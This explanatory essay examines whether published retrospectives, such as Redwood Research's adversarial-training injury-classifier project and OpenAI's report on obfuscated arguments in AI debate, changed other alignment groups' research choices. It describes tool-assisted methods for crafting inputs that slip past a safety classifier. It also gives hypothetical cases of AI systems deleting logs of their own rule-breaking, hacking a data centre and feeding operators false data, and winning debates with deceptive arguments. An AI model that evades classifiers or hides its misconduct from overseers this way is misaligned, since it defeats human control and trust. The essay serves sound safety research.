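# Whether published retrospectives changed other alignment groups' research choices

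## What a research retrospective is and what would count as influence

A research retrospective is an account, published by the people who did the work, of what they tried, where it fell short and what they now think. AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. Some of its projects fail because an idea doesn't work, works only on small problems or is overtaken by a newer technique. Groups often move on from these projects without publishing a retrospective. In principle, one could save other groups months or years of work. It is hard to establish whether other groups do change their plans after reading one, because the field is small and much of its discussion happens in private.

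### Who does the work, who pays, and where it appears

Nonprofits, teams inside AI companies, government institutes and university groups all do alignment research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which one researcher compiled largely from organisations' websites, found 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety work (a somewhat wider category than alignment), with about 600 full-time staff. The largest entry was the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 people. The AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind had 40 and 30. About four in five of the organisations had ten people or fewer. These numbers are rough, and a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, replied that 18 would be closer than the 10 people listed for the centre. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed more than 500 people, "in some sense", under a single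 line of work, the company teams that adjust models after their initial training.

Companies fund their own teams, while nonprofits depend mainly on philanthropy. By far the largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave about $409 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Longview Philanthropy came next with $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million. Many groups combine sources. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had won commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. Governments also make grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million pool, including £5.6 million from OpenAI,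 that drew more than 800 applicants.

A grantmaker at a large funder who takes a retrospective seriously can change the direction of several groups at once. But several groups can also change direction together because a funder changed its priorities for an unrelated reason, and the two cases look much the same from outside.

Much of the research appears as posts on public forums. The main one, the AI Alignment Forum, opened in October 2018. Its founders wrote, in a statement quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the site, that two decades earlier they might have built a conference or a journal, but that a website now promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. Some of the work was also hard to publish elsewhere. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* gives *Logical Induction*, a theoretical paper on reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, as an example of a "hard sell" to traditional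 venues. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, also describe work that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets, but that a machine-learning conference would probably reject because, for example, it improves no benchmark score.

Posting on forums is fast, but the founders of the Alignment Journal, which MacKinlay and Riedel announced, judge the feedback there to be extremely uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. The journal has begun inviting papers, and its editors want more negative results, including attempts at formalisation "that failed for an articulable reason". They will reject essays about research agendas unless they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution. An account of why a programme of several years disappointed its own staff could easily be rejected on those grounds, so most retrospectives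 will probably continue to appear on forums and organisations' own websites.

### What separates a retrospective from its neighbours

A retrospective is a public account of a research project or programme by the people who did the work, covering what it achieved, where it fell short and what they concluded. A routine progress report gives interim results from work that its writers assume should continue. An outside critique may reach the same verdict as a retrospective, but its writer did not run the project and usually knows less about what the group tried but never wrote up. A strategy announcement sets out what a group will do next and may not explain how its earlier work turned out.

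Real documents mix these types. Google DeepMind's 2025 post on sparse autoencoders, a technique for making a model's internal workings readable, includes "Negative Results", "Deprioritising" and "Progress Update" in its title. Whether the authors judge their own work matters more than the label.

### Mention, use and redirection

Influence comes in degrees. Suppose, for example, that a nonprofit spends a year training a language model to flag its own mistakes. It then reports in a published retrospective that the project failed, mainly because the people labelling the training data could not agree on what a mistake was.

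A *mention* is a citation of or link to a retrospective with no sign that a decision depended on it. For example, a university lab might list the retrospective among twenty earlier works on self-correction and continue its research unchanged.

*Use* means another group adopts a specific lesson, problem or criterion from the retrospective in its own work or grant rules. For example, it would count as use if a company team preparing a different dataset cited the retrospective, had two people label every item, and discarded the items on which they disagreed.

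*Redirection* means that another group starts, stops or resizes a line of work and cites the retrospective as a reason. For example, a charity that had set aside two researchers for a self-flagging project might cancel it and write that the retrospective persuaded its staff. A government institute might also hire someone to study disagreement among labellers and say that the retrospective showed this to be the obstacle.

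Mentions are the easiest of these to find and the least informative. For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 academic fields about 17,154 of the citations in their own papers. For 54% of the citations, respondents said the cited work had little or no influence on them. Citations to the most highly cited papers were two to three times more likely to reflect substantial influence. The survey did not cover forum posts, where adding a link takes seconds and the share of references that reflect little or no influence may well be higher.

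Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that outsiders who classify citations from the surrounding text can also err in the opposite direction, because they will miss influence that the authors never spelled out. A mention is therefore weak evidence of influence, but it does not rule influence out.

### From publication to a changed choice

For a retrospective to change another group's plans, people in that group have to read it, believe it, judge that it applies to them, and act. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001), a survey of 1,129 Canadian social scientists, uses a finer scale of six stages, in which citation comes two stages before influence. Researchers transmit results to practitioners, who then read and understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a decision, and finally apply or extend them.

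Landry and colleagues found that the main barrier was at the first stage, getting results to practitioners at all. This probably does not apply to alignment retrospectives, because anyone can open a forum post on the day it appears. They are more likely to lose readers at a later stage.

Researchers may still lack the time to read a retrospective. Arb Research organised some 800 links for its 2025 review, spent only about two hours on each entry, and conceded that the result was too long to read. A busy researcher will see a small part of that output, and may know a retrospective only by its title or someone else's one-line summary. A group that reads a retrospective a month after committing its budget will also find it more expensive to apply the lesson.

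Readers must also believe a retrospective's conclusion, and a failed project has more than one possible explanation. Readers of the invented retrospective might accept every number in it and still conclude that the nonprofit wrote poor instructions for its labellers, or gave up too soon. Repeating the work would help settle the dispute, but researchers get little credit for repeating a failure. MacKinlay and Riedel say that even the new journal does not yet plan to support replications of empirical work.

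The reader must then judge whether the lesson applies. The project used one model, one dataset and one kind of task, so a reader with a much stronger model may suspect that the obstacle has gone. This suspicion is often fair in alignment research, because models improve quickly enough to make a two-year-old negative result doubtful. The Alignment Journal's editors ask for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A retrospective whose lesson meets that standard has a better chance of influencing a group with a different set-up.

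A reader who is fully persuaded by a retrospective may still do nothing, and a group can rationally finish a project that it would not start now. The group has hired people for their skill in the old line of work, and its grant may name that line specifically. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that work tends to have less impact the further researchers move from what they did before, across fields, career stages and funding contexts.

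The three degrees of influence give evidence about different parts of this sequence. A mention shows at most that someone knew of the retrospective. Use suggests that a reader believed some part of it and thought it relevant. Only redirection shows that all four steps took place, and only if the group's stated reason is honest.

### Three rival explanations

One group may publish a retrospective in March and another may stop similar work in June without being influenced by it. Three other explanations should be considered in every case.

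One is a *common cause*, a third factor, such as a new result or a private conversation, that affected both the retrospective's authors and the other group. In the invented case, a company might release a model that already flags its own mistakes reliably. The nonprofit then closes its project and writes it up, and the charity cancels its own project for the same reason. The charity may still cite the retrospective as a summary of what both groups had already noticed. Common causes are plentiful because most groups work with the same few families of models and several share a funder.

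Another is private communication before publication. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these forums, wrote in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* (2019) that privately shared drafts on AI safety often drew ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, including some from people who almost never took part in public. Many of the arguments in those comments never reached the published version. These are one person's impressions from several years ago, though several people who replied described the same preference for private drafts, for reasons such as the freedom to be wrong without an audience. Arb Research used only public information for its review and accepted that its picture was therefore off by an unknown factor.

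If the charity's staff read the nonprofit's draft in January, they may have changed their plans before the nonprofit published anything. The nonprofit's experience would then have influenced them without the publication playing a part. Landry and colleagues describe a model in which people become more likely to use research the more sustained their contact with the researchers. If that is right, the groups most likely to take up a lesson are also the ones most likely to have heard it early. Groups that had little contact with the researchers therefore provide stronger evidence that publication had an effect, because they had to rely on the published text.

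The last alternative explanation is that the change was already under way. The charity's managers may have been losing faith in self-flagging for a year and may have used the retrospective as a respectable source to cite. Landry and colleagues call this symbolic use, in which decision-makers cite research to legitimate views they already hold. Documents from before the retrospective, such as a job advertisement or grant application, can reveal this if they already point in the new direction. Even then, the retrospective may have sped up the decision or settled an internal argument, and outsiders can rarely tell how much difference it made.

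### The five cases

Three of the cases come from nonprofits. Redwood Research reported on adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model fails on and training the model on them. Ought wrote about factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small pieces that people or models answer separately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reported that the research directions it began in 2017 had fallen short. Nonprofits suit the question because they depend on outside funding, and their grant pages and fundraising posts often give reasons for a change of plan, with dates.

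The other two cases come from company teams and serve as comparisons because their reception is well documented. Researchers at OpenAI described a flaw they could not fix in debate, a proposed supervision method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it decided to cut back work on sparse autoencoders.

Choosing cases partly for a well-documented reception biases the sample towards influential retrospectives. One that nobody took up would leave no reception to document, so it would probably not be included. The five cases can therefore help show whether and how a retrospective changes another group's choices, but not how often.

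## Redwood Research's account of its adversarial training project

Redwood Research began doing alignment research in 2021, mostly with money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In its first large project, it tried to build an AI system that would never, as far as anyone could tell, make one particular kind of mistake. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) reported that the work had made a system measurably harder to break. Later that year Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, wrote publicly that Redwood had made its results sound better than they were. One argument from that retrospective reappears in the rules of a large 2025 funding round, which makes this a good case for testing how far a repeated argument can be trusted as evidence of influence.

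### The injury classifier

Most earlier AI safety experiments measured how well a system behaved on average. Redwood was interested in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, so good average behavior is not enough. Adversarial training looks promising in such settings because people deliberately search for a model's failures. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sat on Redwood's board, proposed the project.

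Redwood wanted a type of failure that ordinary people could recognise but nobody could define in code, and it chose injuries in fiction. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, and they stood in for whatever a future system must never do. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. One language model, the generator, read three sentences of a fan fiction story and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury or made an existing one worse. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the system discarded the sentence and had the generator propose another until one passed.

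Redwood trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 snippets labelled by contractors. Each snippet was a three-sentence prompt with a proposed continuation. Redwood then had people attack the classifier, added the results to the training data and trained again. In the simplest attack, contractors used a web interface that displayed the classifier's score and tried to write snippets that described an injury but scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training snippets. Redwood then used GPT-3, a much larger language model, to paraphrase the successful snippets, which gave 12,514 more for people to label.

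Redwood built tools to help contractors with the last attack. The contractors started from a snippet that already described an injury and edited it until the classifier's score fell below 5%, while keeping the injury clear. The interface highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. Clicking on a word listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The contractors produced 4,904 training snippets this way. When Redwood switched to a newly trained classifier partway through, the contractors' time per success rose from 13 minutes to 22.

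The filter's threshold mattered as much as the classifier's training. A filter that rejects every sentence is safe but useless, so Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to compare the quality of filtered and unfiltered continuations, ignoring injuries. If filtered continuations won half the comparisons, filtering had not reduced quality. The researchers chose the strictest threshold at which they were confident that filtered continuations won more than 48%. This was about 0.2%, so the system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 1 in 500 chance of containing an injury. It rejected 50% to 60% of the generator's proposals, but readers barely noticed a difference in quality.

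Such strictness probably has little downside only for some tasks. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, and Ziegler conceded in an August 2022 interview, published by Filan as *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that such a conservative filter would probably not work for a task with less freedom.

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's sentences introduced an injury. Redwood estimated a failure rate of 0.003% with the baseline classifier and the strict threshold, and 0.002% with the final, adversarially trained classifier. These estimates correct for repeated sampling. If the classifier accepts a share *p* of the sentences proposed for a prompt, the system draws about 1/*p* sentences before one passes, and each draw is another chance to miss an injury. Redwood therefore weighted each prompt by 1/*p*, estimating *p* from 100 sample sentences. The failure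 rate is the weighted share of accepted sentences that contain an injury.

The difference between 0.003% and 0.002% means very little, because each classifier missed only two of the 2,447 snippets that contained injuries, in a test set of 100,033. The 95% confidence interval for the baseline ran from zero to 0.007%. Nearly all the improvement on ordinary stories therefore came from the baseline classifier and its threshold, before any adversarial training.

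Adversarial training made the classifier harder to beat. Contractors using the tools took about 26 minutes to beat the final classifier, compared with 13 for the baseline. The final classifier also resisted most of the snippets that had beaten earlier versions. The snippets that beat the final version worked nearly as well on earlier ones, which suggests that training had fixed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

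### The retrospective

Some readers were unconvinced from the start. Oliver Habryka, a prominent member of the forum where Redwood announced the results, commented that he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and that a doubling seemed to be the result that mattered. Ziegler replied that he had also hoped for more, and in the August interview he told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

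The forum user dmz published Redwood's retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, on 17 September 2022. He wrote that Redwood had aimed for a system that never produced an injury and had fallen well short. Failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. He also wrote that the tone of the original announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood added a note saying so at the top of the old post.

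The retrospective also contained new experiments. Redwood's classifiers, at 304 million parameters, were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in a held-out set to be free of injuries, although labellers had marked most such rewrites as injurious. Training had apparently raised the scores enough to matter at a threshold of 0.2%, but not nearly enough for the classifier to judge these snippets injurious at 50%.

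Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, then used the tools to look for something worse. In about 40 minutes he produced a tender scene in a garden in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass. Redwood also lowered its estimate of how much the tools helped. In an informal test for the paper, one contractor had found adversarial examples about ten times as fast with the word-replacement tool as without it. A follow-up comparison found that the tools made the search about twice as fast, though Redwood guessed that they would help more with finding examples as blatant as Thomas's.

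dmz denied that any of this amounted to a clean negative result, because bad choices in the training process could explain the failure. The contractors' instructions rewarded low scores, so they wrote borderline cases, such as an oblique remark implying that somebody had cut a throat the day before. The classifier therefore never trained on blatant failures like the exploding eyes. Redwood had also updated the classifier only once while it was collecting examples with the final tools. Contractors could use the same trick repeatedly, and the classifier could learn to recognise the trick. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from this, with no improvement elsewhere.

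His third criticism, the most widely repeated, concerned the task. In one snippet from the paper, a character who is throwing punches says "Say hello to my brother Advik in Inferno", which implies that the brother is dead. A model that was trying to avoid injuries could still miss this. A larger model would miss it less often, but that would teach researchers little about alignment, because the mistake came from a lack of understanding rather than from the model's aims.

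Redwood was worried about catastrophes that an AI system would need skill to cause. Ziegler's example was a system that hacks the data centre it runs in and feeds its operators false data so that everything looks fine. A weak system could not do this by accident, and a capable system with the right incentives can simply not do it. He therefore proposed tasks in which only a competent model can fail. In the injury project, this would have meant counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the generator itself. A weak generator would then almost never fail, and any generator that did would have to know something about describing injuries.

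Ziegler remained optimistic about adversarial training, calling it one of the most promising ways to handle high-stakes failures, and Redwood planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check. When a reader asked why the project was over if the team knew how to improve it, he answered that Redwood could learn faster in toy settings and that the changes would have meant starting almost from scratch. He took the results as evidence that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily "while making lots of mistakes", but as only weak evidence about what better execution might achieve. A group that abandoned adversarial training because of this retrospective would therefore have drawn a stronger conclusion than Ziegler did.

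### A funder's preference for competent failures

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for technical AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) put planned spending at roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. The accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), described 21 research areas and what the funder wanted to see in each.

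In several of these areas, Open Philanthropy asked for work on "competent violations", in which an AI system breaks its developers' rules through actions that serve some goal and continue to serve it over several steps or when the situation varies. For example, an AI agent that deletes a log file from a company's server because it took the log for a temporary file has made a mistake. The violation is competent if the log recorded something the agent had done against instructions, and the agent looked for another way to delete it after the first attempt failed. Open Philanthropy admitted that there is no sharp line between the two. It drew the distinction because it expected incompetent failures to disappear as developers made their models more capable, which is also the core of Ziegler's argument.

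Applicants who wanted to study jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules) or similar misbehaviour that nobody had asked for had to focus on competent violations to be eligible. The criterion was only a preference for work on alternatives to adversarial training or on deliberately planting hidden misbehaviour in models. In the guide's entry on alternatives to adversarial training, Open Philanthropy linked to the retrospective and recommended Ziegler's argument that future projects should change the task "so that catastrophes require competence".

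Open Philanthropy, a funder with a large budget, applied a specific criterion and referred applicants to the retrospective for the reasoning, which counts as use. It did not say that the retrospective had led it to fund, drop or resize anything, so this does not count as redirection.

Even the weaker grade needs some care, because recommending a text as further reading doesn't mean the idea came from it. This idea could have reached Open Philanthropy by other routes. Holden Karnofsky was its co-chief executive in September 2022 and also sat on Redwood's board. Ziegler thanked him for detailed feedback on a draft of the retrospective. In their paper, Ziegler and his colleagues also thanked Karnofsky for reading drafts and credited discussions with Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy. Some of the funder's staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. It would be surprising if nobody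 at Open Philanthropy had heard the argument before Ziegler published it.

The argument had also appeared in public before the retrospective. Ziegler made it at some length in Filan's interview a few weeks earlier, including the data centre example. The basic point is in a footnote to the paper: accidental mistakes should become rarer as AI systems improve, while deliberate misbehaviour becomes more worrying. Open Philanthropy also pointed to similar ideas in other groups' work. One group had measured whether an AI agent carries out an attacker's instructions, rather than just getting derailed.

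Redwood's paper also called for research on "relaxed" adversarial training, in which the attacker can point to a class of situations where a model would misbehave without constructing an actual input. Two and a half years later, Open Philanthropy was eager to fund similar work, including methods that search a model's internal activations for states that trigger bad behaviour. Open Philanthropy recommended earlier proposals by Christiano and by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, and Redwood had also cited both men's work on the subject. The simplest explanation for the overlap is that both organisations had read the same researchers, rather than that Redwood influenced Open Philanthropy.

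Open Philanthropy judged adversarial training more harshly than Ziegler did. It wrote that the method generalises poorly in large language models and degrades their general capabilities. The criticism about generalisation fits Ziegler's suspicion that the classifier had learned to recognise the contractors' tricks. The injury project does not support the claim about capabilities, because adversarial training caused no measurable loss of performance on ordinary stories. Open Philanthropy cited the retrospective only on competence, so its decision to look for alternatives seems to have depended on other evidence, probably the many jailbreaks that researchers had found by then.

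Publication most plausibly widened the argument's audience. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics, and most of them would never have spoken to anyone at Redwood. They could read a short public argument before designing an experiment, though it is unknown whether any of them changed a proposal because of it. Open Philanthropy warned that its list of areas was biased towards what its grant evaluators already knew, so their familiarity with Redwood may explain some of the influence that might otherwise be credited to the text.

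### FAR.AI and the evidence from Go

FAR.AI's 2023 agenda draws on Redwood's work for a different purpose. Many proposals for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helper models, such as one that scores the main system's answers during training. Training then rewards the main system for anything that earns a high score, including tricks that exploit the helper's errors. FAR.AI argued that helpers will probably remain exploitable, and that many alignment proposals would fail as a result.

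FAR.AI disputed the idea that better models will make fewer such errors, mainly citing its own experiments on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. It trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and this opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. A later version of the opponent still won 76% of its games when KataGo searched 10 million positions. FAR.AI also cited a decade of research on image classifiers, which attackers could still fool with changes too small for people to see.

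Go programs are narrow, and FAR.AI cited Redwood's work to address the possibility that more general systems might hold up better. Its single sentence on the work said that language models remained exploitable even after significant adversarial training. That is accurate, but the evidence behind it is thin. The classifier was small and had failed to fit its adversarial examples, and Ziegler and colleagues had attributed many of its failures to limited capability. The result therefore provides little evidence about how a much stronger model would do after better training. FAR.AI's argument rested mostly on the Go results, because they came from a system that was already superhuman at its task.

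On the point about competence, FAR.AI agreed that most adversarial examples look like incompetence and that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through mere confusion, but it worried that a capable system would exploit a confused helper. On this view, the injury classifier's silly mistakes matter a great deal, because a misaligned generator would need to get past exactly that kind of classifier. Redwood had reasoned similarly when it let contractors write continuations that its generator would never have produced. The competence criterion therefore suits research on the model that might cause the harm better than research on the filters around that model.

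The agenda recommended measuring how robustness changes as models grow and, above all, designing alignment methods that still work when some of their parts are vulnerable. FAR.AI said it put less emphasis on robustness itself because many researchers already worked on it and progress had been modest. Those reasons concern the whole field, of which the injury project was a small part. FAR.AI's first paper on the Go attack dates from 2022, so the work was very probably under way before anyone there could have read the retrospective. The agenda used the finding that Redwood's classifier remained breakable, but its link to the retrospective is only a mention.

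### Other readers, and the dispute over whether the project was a mistake

The most prominent of the 11 forum posts that link to the retrospective are FAR.AI's agenda, a copy of Open Philanthropy's guide, Redwood's original announcement, a list of voting results from an annual review of forum posts, and an essay against common arguments for interpretability research, which is a different field from adversarial training. Open Philanthropy's guide describes several newer robustness methods, including training against harmful internal states and training a model to reason about its rules before it answers. Open Philanthropy presented these methods as responses to the weaknesses of adversarial training in general and did not connect them with Redwood's experience.

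In the comments under dmz's post, Daniel Dewey singled out the proposal to study competent catastrophes as particularly interesting. Quintin Pope tried the exploding-eyes example on GPT-3, which missed the injury when he simply asked about it but caught it when he had it go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, since he had built the example to defeat one particular classifier, and that the useful test would be to attack the new model with the same tools. Pope agreed that the test would be interesting. The exchange shows that a reader can quickly come to suspect that a newer technique has removed the obstacle, though finding out would take a lot of work.

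More than a year later, Habryka praised the post in a review for a different reason. He was glad to see a group admit that it had overstated something, and he had the impression that Redwood had not made a similar error since. If he was right, the retrospective improved how Redwood reported its research, which is a benefit but different from changing what other groups study.

In March 2023 a group of anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the EA Forum and quoted the retrospective as evidence. They called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising". They wrote that hundreds or even thousands of machine-learning researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models robust, and that the best image classifiers were still right less than half the time under barely perceptible attacks. They added that Redwood had chosen an even harder version of the problem by letting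 attackers write whatever they liked. The critics thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reviewing the literature more thoroughly and talking to some specialists.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had advised Redwood on its follow-up work, disagreed. He replied that one could tell the same story in hindsight about any ambitious project that failed, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but executed the project badly. He said it had taken on two hard goals at once, unrestricted attacks and a definition of failure that only humans could apply, when the first would have been enough, and had been slow to see that its methods would not work.

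The critics replied that they too accepted the choice of problem, but thought Redwood had brought no new idea to it. They said they would correct their post. Dan Hendrycks, who had also worked on robustness, added that image classifiers were the wrong comparison, since other groups, including one at Meta, had already collected human-written examples designed to fool text models. Thomas accepted the comparison with these projects, and said that he had broken one of Meta's models by hand in about ten minutes but had needed the tools to break Redwood's. The charge that Redwood had neglected the literature is only partly fair, since Ziegler and colleagues discussed several of these projects in their paper. But Steinhardt conceded that the team had later lost a few weeks to a problem that specialists would have recognised.

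The argument matters for the question of influence because the two readings lead to different decisions. A group that accepted the critics' original reading would stay away from the problem unless it had a new idea. A group that accepted Steinhardt's would try again with a simpler task and set an early deadline for giving up. The retrospective better supports Steinhardt's reading, since most of Ziegler's diagnoses concern execution and task design, but only a better-executed attempt could rule out the critics' reading.

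In a reply to critics half a year after the September retrospective, Steinhardt said that the team had tried unrestricted attacks in several simpler settings after the paper, made less progress than it wanted and stopped after several months. He thought it should have been able to decide to stop after one or two. For another group deciding whether to start work on adversarial training, this was probably more useful than anything in the retrospective, which had ended with Redwood excited about those experiments. But few people planning a research programme would have thought to look for it in a reply to critics. Redwood has since built its work around what its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* calls "AI control", which aims to manage the risk from AI systems that may be acting against their developers.

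## OpenAI's report of an unsolved flaw in AI debate

Paul Christiano, who proposed Redwood's injury project, had earlier worked at OpenAI on debate, a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. In December 2020 he and Beth Barnes reported that they had tested debate with human players, fixed several problems and then found one they could not fix. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later designed new versions of debate to deal with it, and UK AISI invited other scientists to work on what remained. Geoffrey Irving, who took part in most of the later work, had helped invent debate and had read the report in draft, which weakens what would otherwise be a stronger case of influence than Redwood's.

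### One path through a large argument

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a training method that would reward whichever of two AI systems persuaded a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a long change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second objects to a single step, which calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs and doesn't need to understand the program.

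A full defence of the program would branch into thousands of such points, and the debate follows one path through them. The judge can trust the points left unexamined only if the second system would have steered the debate towards any flaw. The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited computing power could settle very hard questions this way, but the proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. It was not known whether real systems, which have limits, could still find a flaw and steer towards it.

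### The human experiments

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, used counterintuitive physics questions about subjects such as icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. People played the debaters. Judges had to get full marks on a short critical reasoning test but answer at least one easy physics question wrong, so the debate questions were probably too hard for them.

Dishonest debaters soon found tricks. Some avoided precise answers, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims. Each new round then addressed one disputed claim from the round before, and the last round decided the winner. Other debaters used an ambiguous word early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement and question the copy later, since the copy has not seen the rest of the argument. People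 can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. Dishonest debaters could also return to the same question forever, so the researchers began deducting part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic.

None of these rules helped against what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater defends a false answer with a long chain of reasoning. The chain contains a fatal error, but neither debater knows where it is.

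### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into four subclaims, exactly one of which is false. The honest debater chooses one to challenge, the dishonest debater splits that one into four more, and so on for five rounds. The error could be in any of 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, places (*b*<sup>*d*</sup> for *b* subclaims per round and *d* rounds). An honest debater who can recognise the false subclaim each time reaches the error in five choices. One who has to guess has a one in four chance of being right in each round, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the error. With ten rounds, that chance falls to about one in a million.

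The honest debater may be quite sure that the claim is false and still have to guess which part of the argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

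Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that testing a number is far easier than factoring it. The physics arguments worried them more, because nothing obvious distinguished the bad ones from the good. They also gave a general recipe in which the debater picks a related statement that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for this statement, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats.

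Formal logic shows why this works. A debater defending a false claim F can choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and the debater can split both again in the same way.

If a judge rejected every long argument whose opponent said it contained a hidden error, a dishonest debater could defeat a sound argument by saying the same about it. In the example with 1,024 places, each step of the false argument has about a 99.9% chance of being right, so a judge who checks one step will almost certainly find nothing wrong, just as with a sound argument. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, they found that the judge would often have to be at least 99% confident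 about a single step to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

They concluded debate could be relied on only where random checking would expose a false argument, either because the argument is small or because overturning it would take many errors. They believed many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments. They thought the problem also affected iterated amplification, a related proposal in which an AI system answers hard questions by combining answers to easier ones, much as in Ought's work on factored cognition.

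### Readers who were not put off

Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarised the report within weeks in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021). Writing in a personal capacity, he called the flaw a challenging problem but was unsure whether it would matter in practice. He suspected that techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it, but he was confused about how and wanted to see more work on it.

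Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher whom Barnes and Christiano had thanked for helpful conversations, replied in January 2021 with a case for debate. He now thought it was probably the most exciting direction in safety research, a big change from his first impression. His objections to the report were mostly about how far its findings would generalise. He noted that the physics questions sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics, so the honest debaters may have known too little. Nobody had yet shown the arguments to leading physicists who had practised on such questions. The debaters also could not make predictions and test them, which Ngo considered one of the best ways to resolve verbal confusion. He also thought Barnes and Christiano had set too high a standard by hoping to extract everything an AI system knows, when reliable access to part of it would already be useful.

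Ngo was comparing his view with the one he held when he first read about debate, and most of his nine reasons for changing his mind had nothing to do with the experiments. They included the usefulness of AI systems that only answer questions, and the possibility that debate would make such systems more capable as well as safer. The report therefore shouldn't be credited with his change of mind, but his reply does show that an informed reader could accept the finding without becoming less interested in the method.

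His doubt about the debaters' expertise was fair, and further experiments could have resolved it. A reader of the report asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had done so systematically.

Anthropic also went ahead with debate. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a 2023 talk, Sam Bowman described debate between AI systems with a human judge as his team's main agenda for this kind of supervision. He credited the 2018 proposal and later work by Barnes, Irving and others, and his slides linked to the 2020 report. The link is only a mention of the report, and Bowman presented the agenda as growing out of a longer series of ideas.

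### Writing out the whole argument

The first major theoretical response came nearly three years after the report, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The three researchers, all then at Google DeepMind, tried to remove the assumption of unlimited computing power. In the simplest version of their method, the first system writes out every step of its argument in a form that people could check. The second points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest system needs little more computing power than the reasoning itself requires, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

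Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the method to questions on which people disagree. Suppose a system is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one study as clearly flawed. It has to state the probability that a person would agree, say three in four. If its opponent objects, the researchers ask several people, and the first system wins if about three quarters of them agree.

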